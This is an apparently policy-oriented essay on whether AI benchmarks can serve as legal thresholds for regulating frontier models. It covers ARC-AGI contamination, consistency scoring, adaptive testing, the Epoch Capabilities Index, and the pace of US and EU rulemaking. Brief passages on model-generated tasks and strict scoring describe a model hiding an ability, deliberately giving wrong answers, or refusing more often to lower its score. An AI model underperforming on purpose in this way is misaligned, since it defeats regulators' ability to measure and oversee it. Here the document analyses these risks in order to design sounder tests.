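Models receive ARC-AGI puzzles as grids of numbers, and each number stands for a fixed color. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the instructions didn't name the test or mention the colors. The model's written reasoning still correctly matched 3 to green ("Target is Green (3)") and 6 to magenta. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material.

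Practice on puzzles in a familiar format can weaken a novelty test even when every task in the test is new to the model. This differs from SWE-bench Verified, where the answers themselves leaked. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles in the same style as the hidden ones, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the hidden puzzles may closely resemble ones the model has practiced, leaving it little to learn during the test.

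The color code shows that Gemini 3 knew the format. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much this helped or tell whether the exposure was deliberate. Some exposure was almost inevitable, since the training puzzles have been public since 2019.

The foundation tried to prevent the problem in ARC-AGI-3 by making the hidden games unlike the public ones, but it may have only partly succeeded. Guanghan Ning runs a private collection of interactive puzzle games called Witness, and The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 improved far less on it than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this fits training on games of the same type, although Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president,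 replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning. He has a point, because these are two games in one person's collection, but the results are still a reason to check any high score against puzzles from a different designer.

### Solving a puzzle and grasping its rule

Beger and colleagues asked whether a model that solves a puzzle has understood it. For each of the 400 public training puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, they gave five models from early 2026 the usual examples and set five further tasks:

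| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Definition | Write a program that carries out the rule |
| Classification | Decide which of five new pairs follow the rule |
| Generation | Make a new pair that follows it |
| Editing | Repair a pair that breaks it |
| Inversion | Work backward from an answer to a possible starting grid |

The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way but completed all five tasks for only 21% to 58%. The gap for individual models ranged from 25 to 52 percentage points. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made, models completed all five tasks only 1% to 8% of the time.

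Part of the gap comes from requiring success on every task. A model that succeeds at each task 90% of the time, independently, will complete all five only 59% of the time. But the models were also inconsistent. Sometimes a model wrote a correct program for the rule and then got another task wrong. On the public puzzles, a model's wrong answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time, so it usually wasn't applying one mistaken rule consistently. The researchers also retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles for which it had completed every task. Over ten new versions of the tasks, it failed at least once on 15 puzzles.

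The ranking also changed under the stricter score, which matters for any threshold based on a reference model. MiniMax M2.5 solved 73% of the public puzzles and Kimi K2.5 solved 63%, but Kimi completed all five tasks for 39% of the puzzles and MiniMax for 21%. If Kimi were the reference model, MiniMax would be covered under the ordinary score but exempt under the stricter one.

The researchers checked that someone on their team could solve each new puzzle, but they didn't give people the five tasks, so the study doesn't show how well people would do. Many people who can complete a grid can't write a program. The researchers also ran most models at low reasoning effort, and later models may do better. The results are still good evidence that a correct grid shows less understanding than it seems to, and that a regulator could measure understanding more reliably by asking several different questions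 about each puzzle.

### An early warning or a taste for puzzles

The best argument for the series is its record with reasoning models. *ARC-AGI-3* describes ARC-AGI-1 as the only benchmark at the time that precisely identified their arrival. The foundation is judging its own test, but the scores support the claim fairly well. They barely rose while language models grew 10,000-fold, then jumped with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. The growth would have triggered a compute threshold, but the change in method might not have, because such a threshold doesn't count run-time computation.

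Turning that warning into a trigger would have been harder. If the threshold had been 50%, the first system to cross it would have been a 2024 contest entry that was built to solve the puzzles and scored 55.5% on the private ones. OpenAI's o3 followed soon afterwards. A regulator watching the scores would still have noticed something important, even though an automatic threshold would have applied to the wrong system first.

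ARC-AGI-3 provided no comparable warning of programming ability. GPT-5.5 scored under 1% on it but about 80% on SWE-bench Verified. Even allowing for the faults of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5 was clearly a capable programmer, and a law that applied only to models with respectable scores on ARC-AGI-3 would have exempted it.

Critics can also point out that the test is narrow. ARC Prize accepts that the games have fixed rules and goals and aren't open-ended like the real world. It had expected people to remain more efficient than AI at learning them, but GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI. That is consistent with what it said at the test's launch, but it means that even a perfect score doesn't settle whether a system is general by ARC Prize's own standard.

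The scores reflect more than skill at puzzles, and the criticism goes too far if it implies otherwise. Faisal reports that ARC Prize thinks the same abilities, such as planning, memory and exploration, contributed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. General-purpose models that do well on ARC-AGI-3 also tend to do well on other tasks, so a high score from such a model is a good reason to examine it more closely.

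Knoop and Chollet (2025) wrote in *ARC Prize Foundation* that, unlike most benchmarks for leading models, theirs was "not trying to measure AI risk". But the foundation does want to influence policy, and it counts regulators among those it aims to guide toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its independence therefore matters, because whoever defines AGI can also bring regulation forward or delay it, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out. According to ARC Prize, five AI companies sponsored the development of ARC-AGI-3, and the foundation set up an academic panel to audit its testing. That may be enough for a research benchmark, but companies should not fund a test whose scores decide which of them have legal duties.

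## Tests that change with the model being tested

Each new version of ARC-AGI replaced the whole previous test, which would have reset any legal threshold tied to the series. Some other tests change a few questions at a time or choose different questions for each model. These tests can stay difficult and unfamiliar for longer than a fixed task list, but two developers may then face different questions under the same law.

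### Open-endedness

A regulator could also watch what a system produces over time instead of setting it questions. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines a system as open-ended if an observer finds the sequence of artifacts it produces both novel and learnable. An artifact could be an aircraft design, a proof or a game strategy.

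Both conditions concern how well the observer can predict what comes next. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact number T after studying the first t. The system is novel if, for every T, there is a later artifact T′ that is harder to predict:

ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

It is learnable if studying more artifacts always reduces the error, so that for t < t′ < T

ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

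An engineer who has studied 100 of a system's aircraft designs might predict design 110 fairly well and design 200 badly. After studying 150 designs, the engineer should predict design 200 better. Random static on a television is not novel in this sense, because a viewer who knows it is random finds later static no harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels continues to surprise the viewer but isn't learnable, because earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

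Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues point out that a mouse could learn nothing from the aircraft designs, while an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might find nothing new in them. A law would therefore have to name an observer, such as a panel of engineers or a particular version of a language model, and fix in advance how to measure its errors. The regulator could then measure them, but upgrading the language model might make the same designs predictable, so the system would no longer count as open-ended even though it hadn't changed.

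The result also depends on how long the test runs. No finite test can confirm that more surprising artifacts will always follow, so Hughes and colleagues allow open-endedness to be judged over a limited time horizon. AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in simulated 3D worlds, kept showing new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty leveled off. It would therefore qualify as open-ended in a three-week test but not in a three-month one.

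Open-endedness also differs from generality. The Go program AlphaGo meets the definition because it kept finding strategies that surprised human experts and taught them something, but it can only play Go. Hughes and colleagues judged that the foundation models of 2024, including general language models, were not yet open-ended, so a trigger based on their definition would have covered AlphaGo but not GPT-4.

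The definition is more useful to someone designing a test. New questions should be hard to predict from old ones, so that developers cannot prepare for them. They must also measure the same ability as the old ones, or scores from different months cannot be compared. Test makers have tried replacing questions regularly, having models generate them, having people write ones that current models get wrong, and choosing them from a large pool to suit each model.

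### Questions that change every month

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) takes its material from recent mathematics competitions, news articles, research abstracts and datasets. One task asks the model to correct typos in a new abstract without changing anything else, and another to put the shuffled sentences of a recent film's plot back in order. A program checks each answer against a known correct one. Each update replaces about a sixth of the 1,000 questions, mainly from the oldest and easiest tasks, so the whole test is replaced in about six months. New questions stay private for a month.

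The ranking of models hardly changed over the first two updates, with rank correlations above 0.997, but average scores fell by about 1.2%. A drop of that size would take an unchanged model from 58.5% to below a fixed threshold of 58%. A reference model's score would work better as a threshold because that score would fall too.

LiveBench has continued to grow, and *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers support claims of record results, analyzed 58 models on 21 of LiveBench's datasets. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) introduces a similar benchmark for discoveries in biology and mentions others for programming and forecasting. The answer to a forecasting question can't leak, since nobody knows it yet, but a regulator would have to wait for the event before marking the test. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measures how well a model predicts newly published text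 instead of asking it questions. This is objective, but it compares base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions, so it is a poor guide to what a finished product can do with tools.

Recent material prevents models from memorizing the answers, but the tasks may still be familiar. The Bundle, the imaginary set of single-task programs, could include one program for typos and another for film plots, and both would keep working each time the test's material is updated.

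### Tasks that models generate

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) uses a language model to invent tasks. This model, called the "scientist," proposes a group of related tasks, has the model under test attempt them, and uses the results to propose more, looking for surprising successes and failures. A model can also grade the answers when no program can. AutoBencher, a 2024 system, also uses a language model to search for questions that meet stated goals, such as being difficult for current models.

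These methods could help a regulator find abilities that a developer has missed. They are less suitable for setting a threshold, because the scientist chooses new tasks based on the model's earlier results. If two models each succeed at 60% of their tasks, one may have faced much harder tasks than the other.

Grading is also uncertain. *Automated Capability Discovery* argues that recognizing a good solution is often easier than producing one. White and colleagues found some evidence against this in a small experiment with logic puzzles and competition mathematics, where a model that struggled with a question also struggled to judge answers to it. They did not consider the result definitive, and later models may judge better. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) partly addresses the problem by having models generate questions from textbooks,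 so an examiner can check the questions against an authoritative source.

In *Automated Capability Discovery*, the scientist model, which sets the tasks, may also be the model being tested. A legal test should not allow this, because a model that was hiding an ability could avoid setting tasks that required it.

### Questions written to defeat current models

Dynabench, a research platform from 2021, had people write questions that a current model got wrong but other people could answer. When a better model arrived, the writers could repeat this with the new model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to find elementary tasks that the leading models still fail. One task is to count how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

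Between May and July 2026, the team at Google kept a question only if at least one model on a panel failed it at least once in four attempts. They wrote variants of each question with different names, layouts or details, and had four people try the original. The final benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four. They then tested 18 models, 16 of which came out after the writing ended. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

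Selecting questions that models fail also selects faulty questions. Kelly and colleagues first removed question families if fewer than three of the four people had solved the original question. An audit then removed 115 of the remaining 251 families for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task. A regulator using this method would need a similar audit before any score had legal consequences.

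The method also disadvantages the models on the panel, since their mistakes determined which questions stayed. If one of them were the reference model, its score would be artificially low and the threshold would cover too many models.

### A model's best and worst performance

Kelly and colleagues mainly wanted to measure consistency. Under their strictest measure, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. Their most lenient measure requires one correct answer out of 16. They estimated both measures from six answers to each question.

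| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 correct | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 98.5% |

The five leading models averaged 86% on the strict measure. Small differences between models on a single try become large ones when every answer has to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers must be right.

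People might not do well on the strict measure either. They answered the original questions in the final benchmark correctly 90.8% of the time. Someone with that chance of success on each of 16 independent attempts would succeed on all 16 only 21% of the time. Kelly and colleagues did not test people on the variants or ask them to repeat questions, so they have no human score for consistency.

Whether a law should use a model's best or worst performance depends on the law's purpose. If a hospital wants to let a model schedule treatments without supervision, consistency matters more. If a model could help somebody make a weapon, its best performance matters more, because the person can ask 16 times and use the one good answer. A trigger for catastrophic risk should therefore count the best of several attempts. On the strict measure, a threshold of 80% would cover GPT-6 Astra but exempt Claude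 Fable 5.2, which completed about twice as many freelance projects to a professional standard on the Remote Labor Index.

A strict measure is also easier to game. If a model that could answer everything correctly gives a wrong answer 5% of the time on purpose, its strict score, which requires all 16 answers to be right, falls from 100% to about 44% (0.95¹⁶). Its lenient score, which requires only one right answer, barely changes. Weak elicitation has a similar effect. Lowering the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reduced its strict score from 80.5% to 63.1% but left its lenient score at 100%.

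Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score on the strict measure by 4.4 points. If a legal trigger scored refusals this way, a developer could lower its model's score by making the model refuse more often.

Almost every model gets full marks on this benchmark under the lenient measure, so a regulator would have to combine that measure with much harder questions. Those questions would also need to test abilities relevant to the risk being regulated. Mistakes in seeing what was in a picture made up 73% of wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, but interpreting images matters little for most cyberattacks.

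### Matching questions to ability

Exam designers have a standard way to work out which questions are worth asking. In item response theory, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. The information that the answer gives about the model's ability is

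I = a²P(1 − P)

The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. With a = 1, the number of questions needed for a standard error of 0.2 rises steeply as they become too easy:

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a correct answer | Information per question | Questions needed, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
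| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 130 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 240 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 1,400 |

This explains why tests saturate. When nearly every question is four units too easy for the leading models, each answer gives about a fourteenth as much information as an answer to a well-matched question. Questions four units too hard give just as little information.

An adaptive test avoids both kinds. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that gives every model the same first question and estimates the model's ability from its answer. The test then repeatedly selects the question that gives the most information at the current estimate and updates the estimate. A model that answers correctly gets harder questions. The test can end after a set number of questions or once the standard error is small enough. In one example, reaching that standard error took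 about 20 questions early in a model's training and more than 80 midway through.

The researchers used the results of 102 language models on six well-known benchmarks to find each question's difficulty and discrimination. They then tested saved versions of six other models from different stages of training. One check was whether a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that measured the same ability. With ten questions, the predictions were off by an average of 20.0 places when the questions were chosen at random and 10.1 places with adaptive testing. With 500 questions, the errors were 9.1 and 8.3, so adaptive testing helps most when a test is short.

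Adaptive testing also avoids many faulty questions, because a question with the wrong answer key is usually poor at separating strong models from weak ones. A random sample of 100 questions from MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, contained 0.75 mislabeled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive sample.

Adaptive selection can delay saturation, but it can't create hard questions. Hofmann and colleagues note that the method assigns the same maximum difficulty to every question that none of the original 102 models solved. A much stronger model would quickly reach those questions, and their difficulty scores could not show which were harder. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regularly updating the difficulty estimates with results from newer models. These updates matter more for a threshold that moves with the best models than for a low fixed one.

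### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same formula to whole benchmarks. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, which together predict the model's score:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Testing the same models on several benchmarks puts the benchmarks' difficulties on a common scale. Suppose an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 0.1, and the old one has a difficulty of 130. A model that scores 73% on the old benchmark has a capability of about 140. If the same model scores 27% on the new benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty is about 150. A later model that scores 50% on the new benchmark therefore has a capability of about 150, even though it was never tested on the old one.

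The real index estimates all these values together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI fixes the scale by always giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150 (*Methodology*). A legal threshold of 150 would mean "as capable as GPT-5" and could stay in force even after every benchmark GPT-5 took was saturated.

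The index assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is not true, but find that a single number still predicts scores fairly well. There are exceptions. Claude models, for example, tend to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a benchmark that uses images. The assumption fails more clearly for people. The LessWrong post *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index with human* points out that most people solve nearly all the puzzles in tests like ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. The post therefore uses four scores instead of one.

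The result also depends on which benchmarks go into the index. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, though the questions would be the same. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) tries to correct for such duplication by giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions.

Only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90% get an ECI. A developer could stay off the index by allowing too few tests, so a regulator would have to run the tests itself. A model that scored 95% on nearly everything would also have no ECI until harder benchmarks appeared. Even when a model has an ECI, saturation makes it less precise. The LessWrong post *a benchmark is a sensor* describes a simplified version of the index in which a score of 50% on a set of very hard mathematics problems fixes a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points,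 while a score of 95% fixes it only to within about 4.

The index estimates all models' scores together, so new results for one model can slightly change another's score. A model at 149.8 might move to 150.1 without anyone retesting it. A law could avoid such changes by using the estimate from a fixed date.

### Different exams for different developers

A developer whose model crosses the threshold may object that equal treatment requires giving competitors the same questions. But if one model gets half of a set of easy questions right and another gets half of a set of hard ones right, treating them alike would be unfair. With a = 1, if the easy questions are at difficulty 1 and the hard ones at difficulty 3, the two models are two units apart in ability.

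Test equating puts scores from different versions of an exam on a common scale, using questions or test-takers that the versions share. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that this is easier with AI than with people, because every model can answer every question. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends running the same systems on the old and new versions of a benchmark, and treating the results as separate if this isn't done.

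Converting a threshold from an old version of a test to a new one can be complicated. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compared two versions of a test by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can complete. Across seven systems, each doubling of the old version's estimate corresponded to growth by a factor of about 2.3 in the new version's estimate. A regulator that multiplied the old threshold by a constant would therefore set the new one too high or too low at some levels of ability. The paper also warns against treating MMLU-Pro as a new version of MMLU, because it has different questions, more answer options and greater reasoning demands.

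Equating adds its own error, and *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) shows how to include it in the final estimate. Suppose the threshold is 2.0 and a model scores 2.1, with a standard error of 0.25 including equating error. The regulator can't be sure the model has crossed the threshold and should test it further.

Some questions may also favor one developer's models over others of equal ability. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) looks for such questions and uses results from half of the developers' models to select fairer questions for testing the other half, so a developer's own results don't influence which questions its models are tested on.

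Professional exams show that it can be legally acceptable to give candidates different questions. The NCLEX, the US licensing exam for nurses, chooses questions based on a candidate's earlier answers and can stop once it is clear whether the candidate is above or below the passing standard. *S2A3* (Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues, 2026) describes how Duolingo could keep its adaptive English test supplied with new questions. The method mixes new questions with established ones, gives the new ones less weight until their difficulty is clear, and limits how often any question appears.

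Testing models differs from testing people in two ways that limit the comparison. Results from thousands of exam candidates give a much more precise estimate of a question's difficulty than results from a few dozen leading models. A candidate also remembers only a few questions, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own servers could record all of them. Limiting how often each question appears would then do little to keep it secret.

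If the threshold is fixed, a regulator can avoid most of the equal-treatment problem by giving every model the same questions, all close to the threshold in difficulty. With a hundred such questions and a = 1, a model exactly at the threshold should get about 50 right, and one two units above it about 88. The test would measure very strong models imprecisely, but it would still show that they were over the threshold. Adaptive selection is easier to justify when the regulator needs to rank the leading models, as it would if the threshold moved with them.

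A developer may also want to check or appeal the result. Repeating an adaptive test could produce different questions and a slightly different score, since models don't always give the same answers. But the regulator can keep a record of the questions, answers and difficulty estimates, from which an independent expert could recalculate the score and see whether removing a disputed question would change the outcome. The four designs differ in how well they allow this and in how much discretion they give the examiner:

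| Design | Same questions for all models | Who or what chooses the questions | How an outsider could check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular updates | Within one update | The maintainers | Mark the answers again once the questions are public |
| Written against current models | Until the next round | Writers and reviewers | Mark the saved answers again |
| Generated by a model | Usually not | The examining model | Review its tasks and its grading |
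| Adaptive selection | No | A formula | Recalculate the score from the record |

A developer has the most to dispute when the tasks are generated, because the examining model may both choose the tasks and grade the answers. An adaptive test involves less discretion than it appears to, since a published formula selects each question. The people who choose the pool of questions and estimate their difficulty have more influence, so a regulator should document those decisions and open them to challenge.

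A fairly small practice set can show developers roughly how their models will score. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their 544 questions, and this sample ranked models almost exactly as the full benchmark did, with a correlation of 0.97.

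## How fast a legal threshold can be updated

Test makers can replace a benchmark's questions every month, but a law that names a benchmark or a score usually changes more slowly. The United States ran into a similar problem when it restricted exports of powerful computers to countries such as Russia and China. It set the threshold in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so the government had to keep raising the threshold and eventually replace the measure.

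### The supercomputer thresholds

*Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000) describes the early changes. It is testimony to a Senate committee from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In January 1996 the government raised the limit for most license-free exports from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS and sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in the first tier, mainly in Western Europe and Japan, needed no license, while exports to the fourth, which included Iran and Libya, were practically banned. The third tier had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, with a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones. The August 2000 figure below comes from a later GAO report, and the last two figures come from GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

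| Limit for countries such as Russia and China | Military buyers | Civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|
| In force at the start of 2000 | 6,500 MTOPS | 12,300 MTOPS |
| Announced in February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| Announced in August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| In force at the end of 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| Announced in January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit for military buyers rose about 29-fold in two years. The increase to 12,500 was due to take effect in August 2000, after a six-month waiting period. That same month, the President announced the increase to 28,000.

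The government raised the limits because it thought it could no longer control computers that were so widely available. A 1995 study, quoted by the GAO, had already concluded that enforcing controls below 7,000 MTOPS would cost too much and burden the computer industry unreasonably. According to IT World Canada, the government expected in 2002 that machines with up to 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would soon be sold in large numbers, and argued that other countries would sell them if the US didn't.

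But the computers had not become less dangerous. Engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter, a military aircraft, on machines of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS. By 2000, Russian and Chinese military buyers could get such machines without a license. Johnson noted that the President's 1999 report acknowledged important military uses for the computers it released from control. The limits therefore tracked how widely available the computers were rather than how dangerous they were. That made some sense for export controls, which achieve little if a buyer can get the same machine elsewhere, but it makes less sense for a law that requires developers to test their models, because testing a dangerous model is still useful when many others are equally capable.

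Raising the limit also didn't address clusters, because the limit applied to each machine separately and a buyer could connect many ordinary computers and divide a calculation among them. In 2000, civilian buyers in Russia and China could import processors of up to 3,500 MTOPS without a license. Eight of these had a combined theoretical speed of 28,000 MTOPS, well above the limit for a complete computer at the time. Johnson asked whether such clusters had made MTOPS obsolete.

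Replacing the performance measure took much longer than changing the number. A 1997 law, reproduced in *50 U.S.C. · Chapter 56*, let the government change the initial limit of 2,000 MTOPS but still based the limit on theoretical performance. By 2006, about six years after Johnson's warning, the government had switched to a new unit, Weighted TeraFlops, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold*. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the controls as "ineffective at best" for several years after MTOPS became obsolete.

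International coordination caused further delay. In December 2002 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, revised its shared list. The US added the revisions to its own rules a year later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

### Changing a US agency rule

A US agency that wants to amend a rule must normally publish a notice, let the public comment, respond to the comments, publish the final rule and wait 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. *Legal Considerations* puts the time from the notice to the final rule at several months to several years. If the rule is economically important, a White House office called OIRA also reviews its costs and benefits and consults other agencies, which typically takes several more months.

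Suppose an agency wants to replace a saturated benchmark. It spends two months drafting the change, three in White House review, two collecting comments, three answering them and one waiting for the rule to take effect. The new benchmark becomes law after 11 months, which is fairly quick for a US rule. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to almost 100% in about half that time.

An agency can skip the waiting period, or even the whole comment process, for "good cause" if it shows that the usual procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security waived the 30-day wait for a rule that stopped sales of certain advanced AI chips to China. The exception would be a poor basis for routine updates, because an agency that knew from the start that its benchmark would become outdated would have trouble presenting each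 replacement as an emergency.

Congress can shorten the process in the statute by limiting the comment period, setting a deadline for the final rule or waiving White House review. The agency would then lose some useful criticism. For example, outside experts might notice during a comment period that a benchmark's tests reject correct answers. SWE-bench Verified had this flaw, and developers relied on the benchmark for over a year before the flaw was found.

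### Who may define the term

An agency also needs legal authority to define the models it regulates. For decades, if a statute was ambiguous, US courts accepted any reasonable interpretation by the agency responsible for it. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended this practice, known as Chevron deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts now decide for themselves what the statute means and follow the agency only if its interpretation persuades them.

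*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. Congress had told the Energy Department to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" but had not expressly let it define the term. In 2010 the department included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued because they thought motors above one horsepower were not small. A court found the statute ambiguous and the department's definition reasonable, so the department won. Today the court would choose whichever of the two definitions it thought more faithful to the statute.

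An AI agency could face the same problem. Suppose Congress regulated "highly capable models" without authorizing anyone to define the term, and the agency chose a threshold of 60% on ten benchmarks. A developer whose model scored 62% could argue in court that the model wasn't highly capable, and the judge would not have to defer to the agency's benchmarks or cutoff.

Congress can largely avoid this by expressly authorizing the agency to define the term and update the definition. *Legal Considerations* therefore argues that Justice Elena Kagan's dissent somewhat overstated the effect when it warned that courts would play a commanding role in AI regulation. But the authorization must be broad enough, because permission to change a compute threshold might not let an agency switch to benchmarks, just as permission to change a number of MTOPS did not by itself provide a new measure. An extremely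 broad authorization could be challenged under constitutional limits on how much power Congress may delegate.

### The EU's slow update

The EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission this authority. Article 51(3) requires it to amend the compute threshold for the upper tier, and add to the benchmarks, "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art (European Commission's *Article 51*). The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months.

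The political decision to start an update has taken longer than the formal procedure would. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reported in January 2025 that France wanted the threshold updated by that August. Germany also wanted it raised, to ease the burden on local companies, according to MLex. In July, independent experts who had helped write the EU's Code of Practice also called for a higher compute threshold (MLex, *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code*, 2025).

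In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year but gave systemic-risk criteria a lower priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that two months later the Commission still had not committed to an update, even though tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. The official text of July 27, 2026, 18 months after France's request, still had the original figure of 10^25 operations.

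The requests were for a higher threshold. Companies that expect to be covered have a strong reason to ask for this, while few companies have a reason to ask for a benchmark that would extend coverage to efficient models below the compute threshold. A regulator that updates its trigger mainly in response to complaints will therefore tend to narrow it.

### Matching the law to the life of a test

Benchmarks can wear out as quickly as the law can change, and sometimes faster:

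| What changed | Time |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, while OpenAI recommended it | About 5 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, from launch to 99.9% with an adapted harness | 6 months |
| ARC-AGI-2, from launch to 92.5% | 16 months |
| SWE-bench Verified, from release until OpenAI stopped reporting it | 18 months |
| US supercomputer limit, from one increase to the next in 2000 | 6 months |
| EU delegated act, objection period only | 3 to 6 months |
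| US agency rule, from notice to final rule | Several months to several years |
| EU compute threshold, after France asked for an update | At least 18 months |

These are prominent benchmarks that developers worked hard to score well on, so others may take longer to saturate. Saturation also matters mainly for thresholds that move with the leading models, since a fixed threshold can still use a saturated benchmark.

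Hobbhahn and colleagues wanted to revise their basket of benchmarks every six months. If each revision needed a delegated act, and the Commission adopted it on the day of the review, the new basket would normally take effect three months later. With a full extension, it would take effect after six months, when the next review was due. Drafting would add to the delay, so a delegated act that listed the benchmarks by name would usually be out of date.

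A rule could instead specify how to choose benchmarks, name a reference model, and let a technical body replace the questions and benchmarks. The legal threshold would remain "as capable as the reference model" while the tests changed. In the US, Congress would need to authorize this clearly, or a developer could argue that each new list was a rule that required public comment. In the EU, lawyers might dispute how much of this choice the Commission could delegate, since Article 51(3) gives the power to the Commission itself.

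Another option is a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as the best score from a year earlier. This avoids new legislation, but the threshold can adjust at the wrong speed. If the 1996 supercomputer limit of 2,000 MTOPS had doubled every January, it would have reached 32,000 in 2000, far above the actual limits at the start of that year, and 128,000 in 2002, well below the limit announced that year. Annual doubling would not have solved the problem of clusters either.

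A law aimed at one specific danger needs fewer updates. If experts can identify a level of biological knowledge at which a model becomes dangerous, the threshold can stay there while the regulator replaces leaked test questions. Agency rulemaking could be fast enough for that, but the law would still need some way to respond to unforeseen dangers.

### Letting experts decide

The EU's scientific panel can prompt action on a model without a change to the threshold. It can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities or poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel and must include the relevant facts and reasons (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026)). The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and designate it for the upper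 tier.

The panel could respond to an efficient model that matches the leading models but was trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, or to one with a suspiciously low benchmark score. If at least a third of the panel's members agree (20 of the current 60), it can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, though the Commission may refuse. But the panel can issue alerts only about general-purpose models, so it couldn't issue one about a dangerous model that only designs proteins.

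An alert can follow soon after a model's release because it requires no new legislation, but the EU was slow to set up the panel. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to start relying on alerts in August 2025. It appointed the experts ten months later, on June 1, 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, and an alert will achieve little if none of them has time to examine the model.

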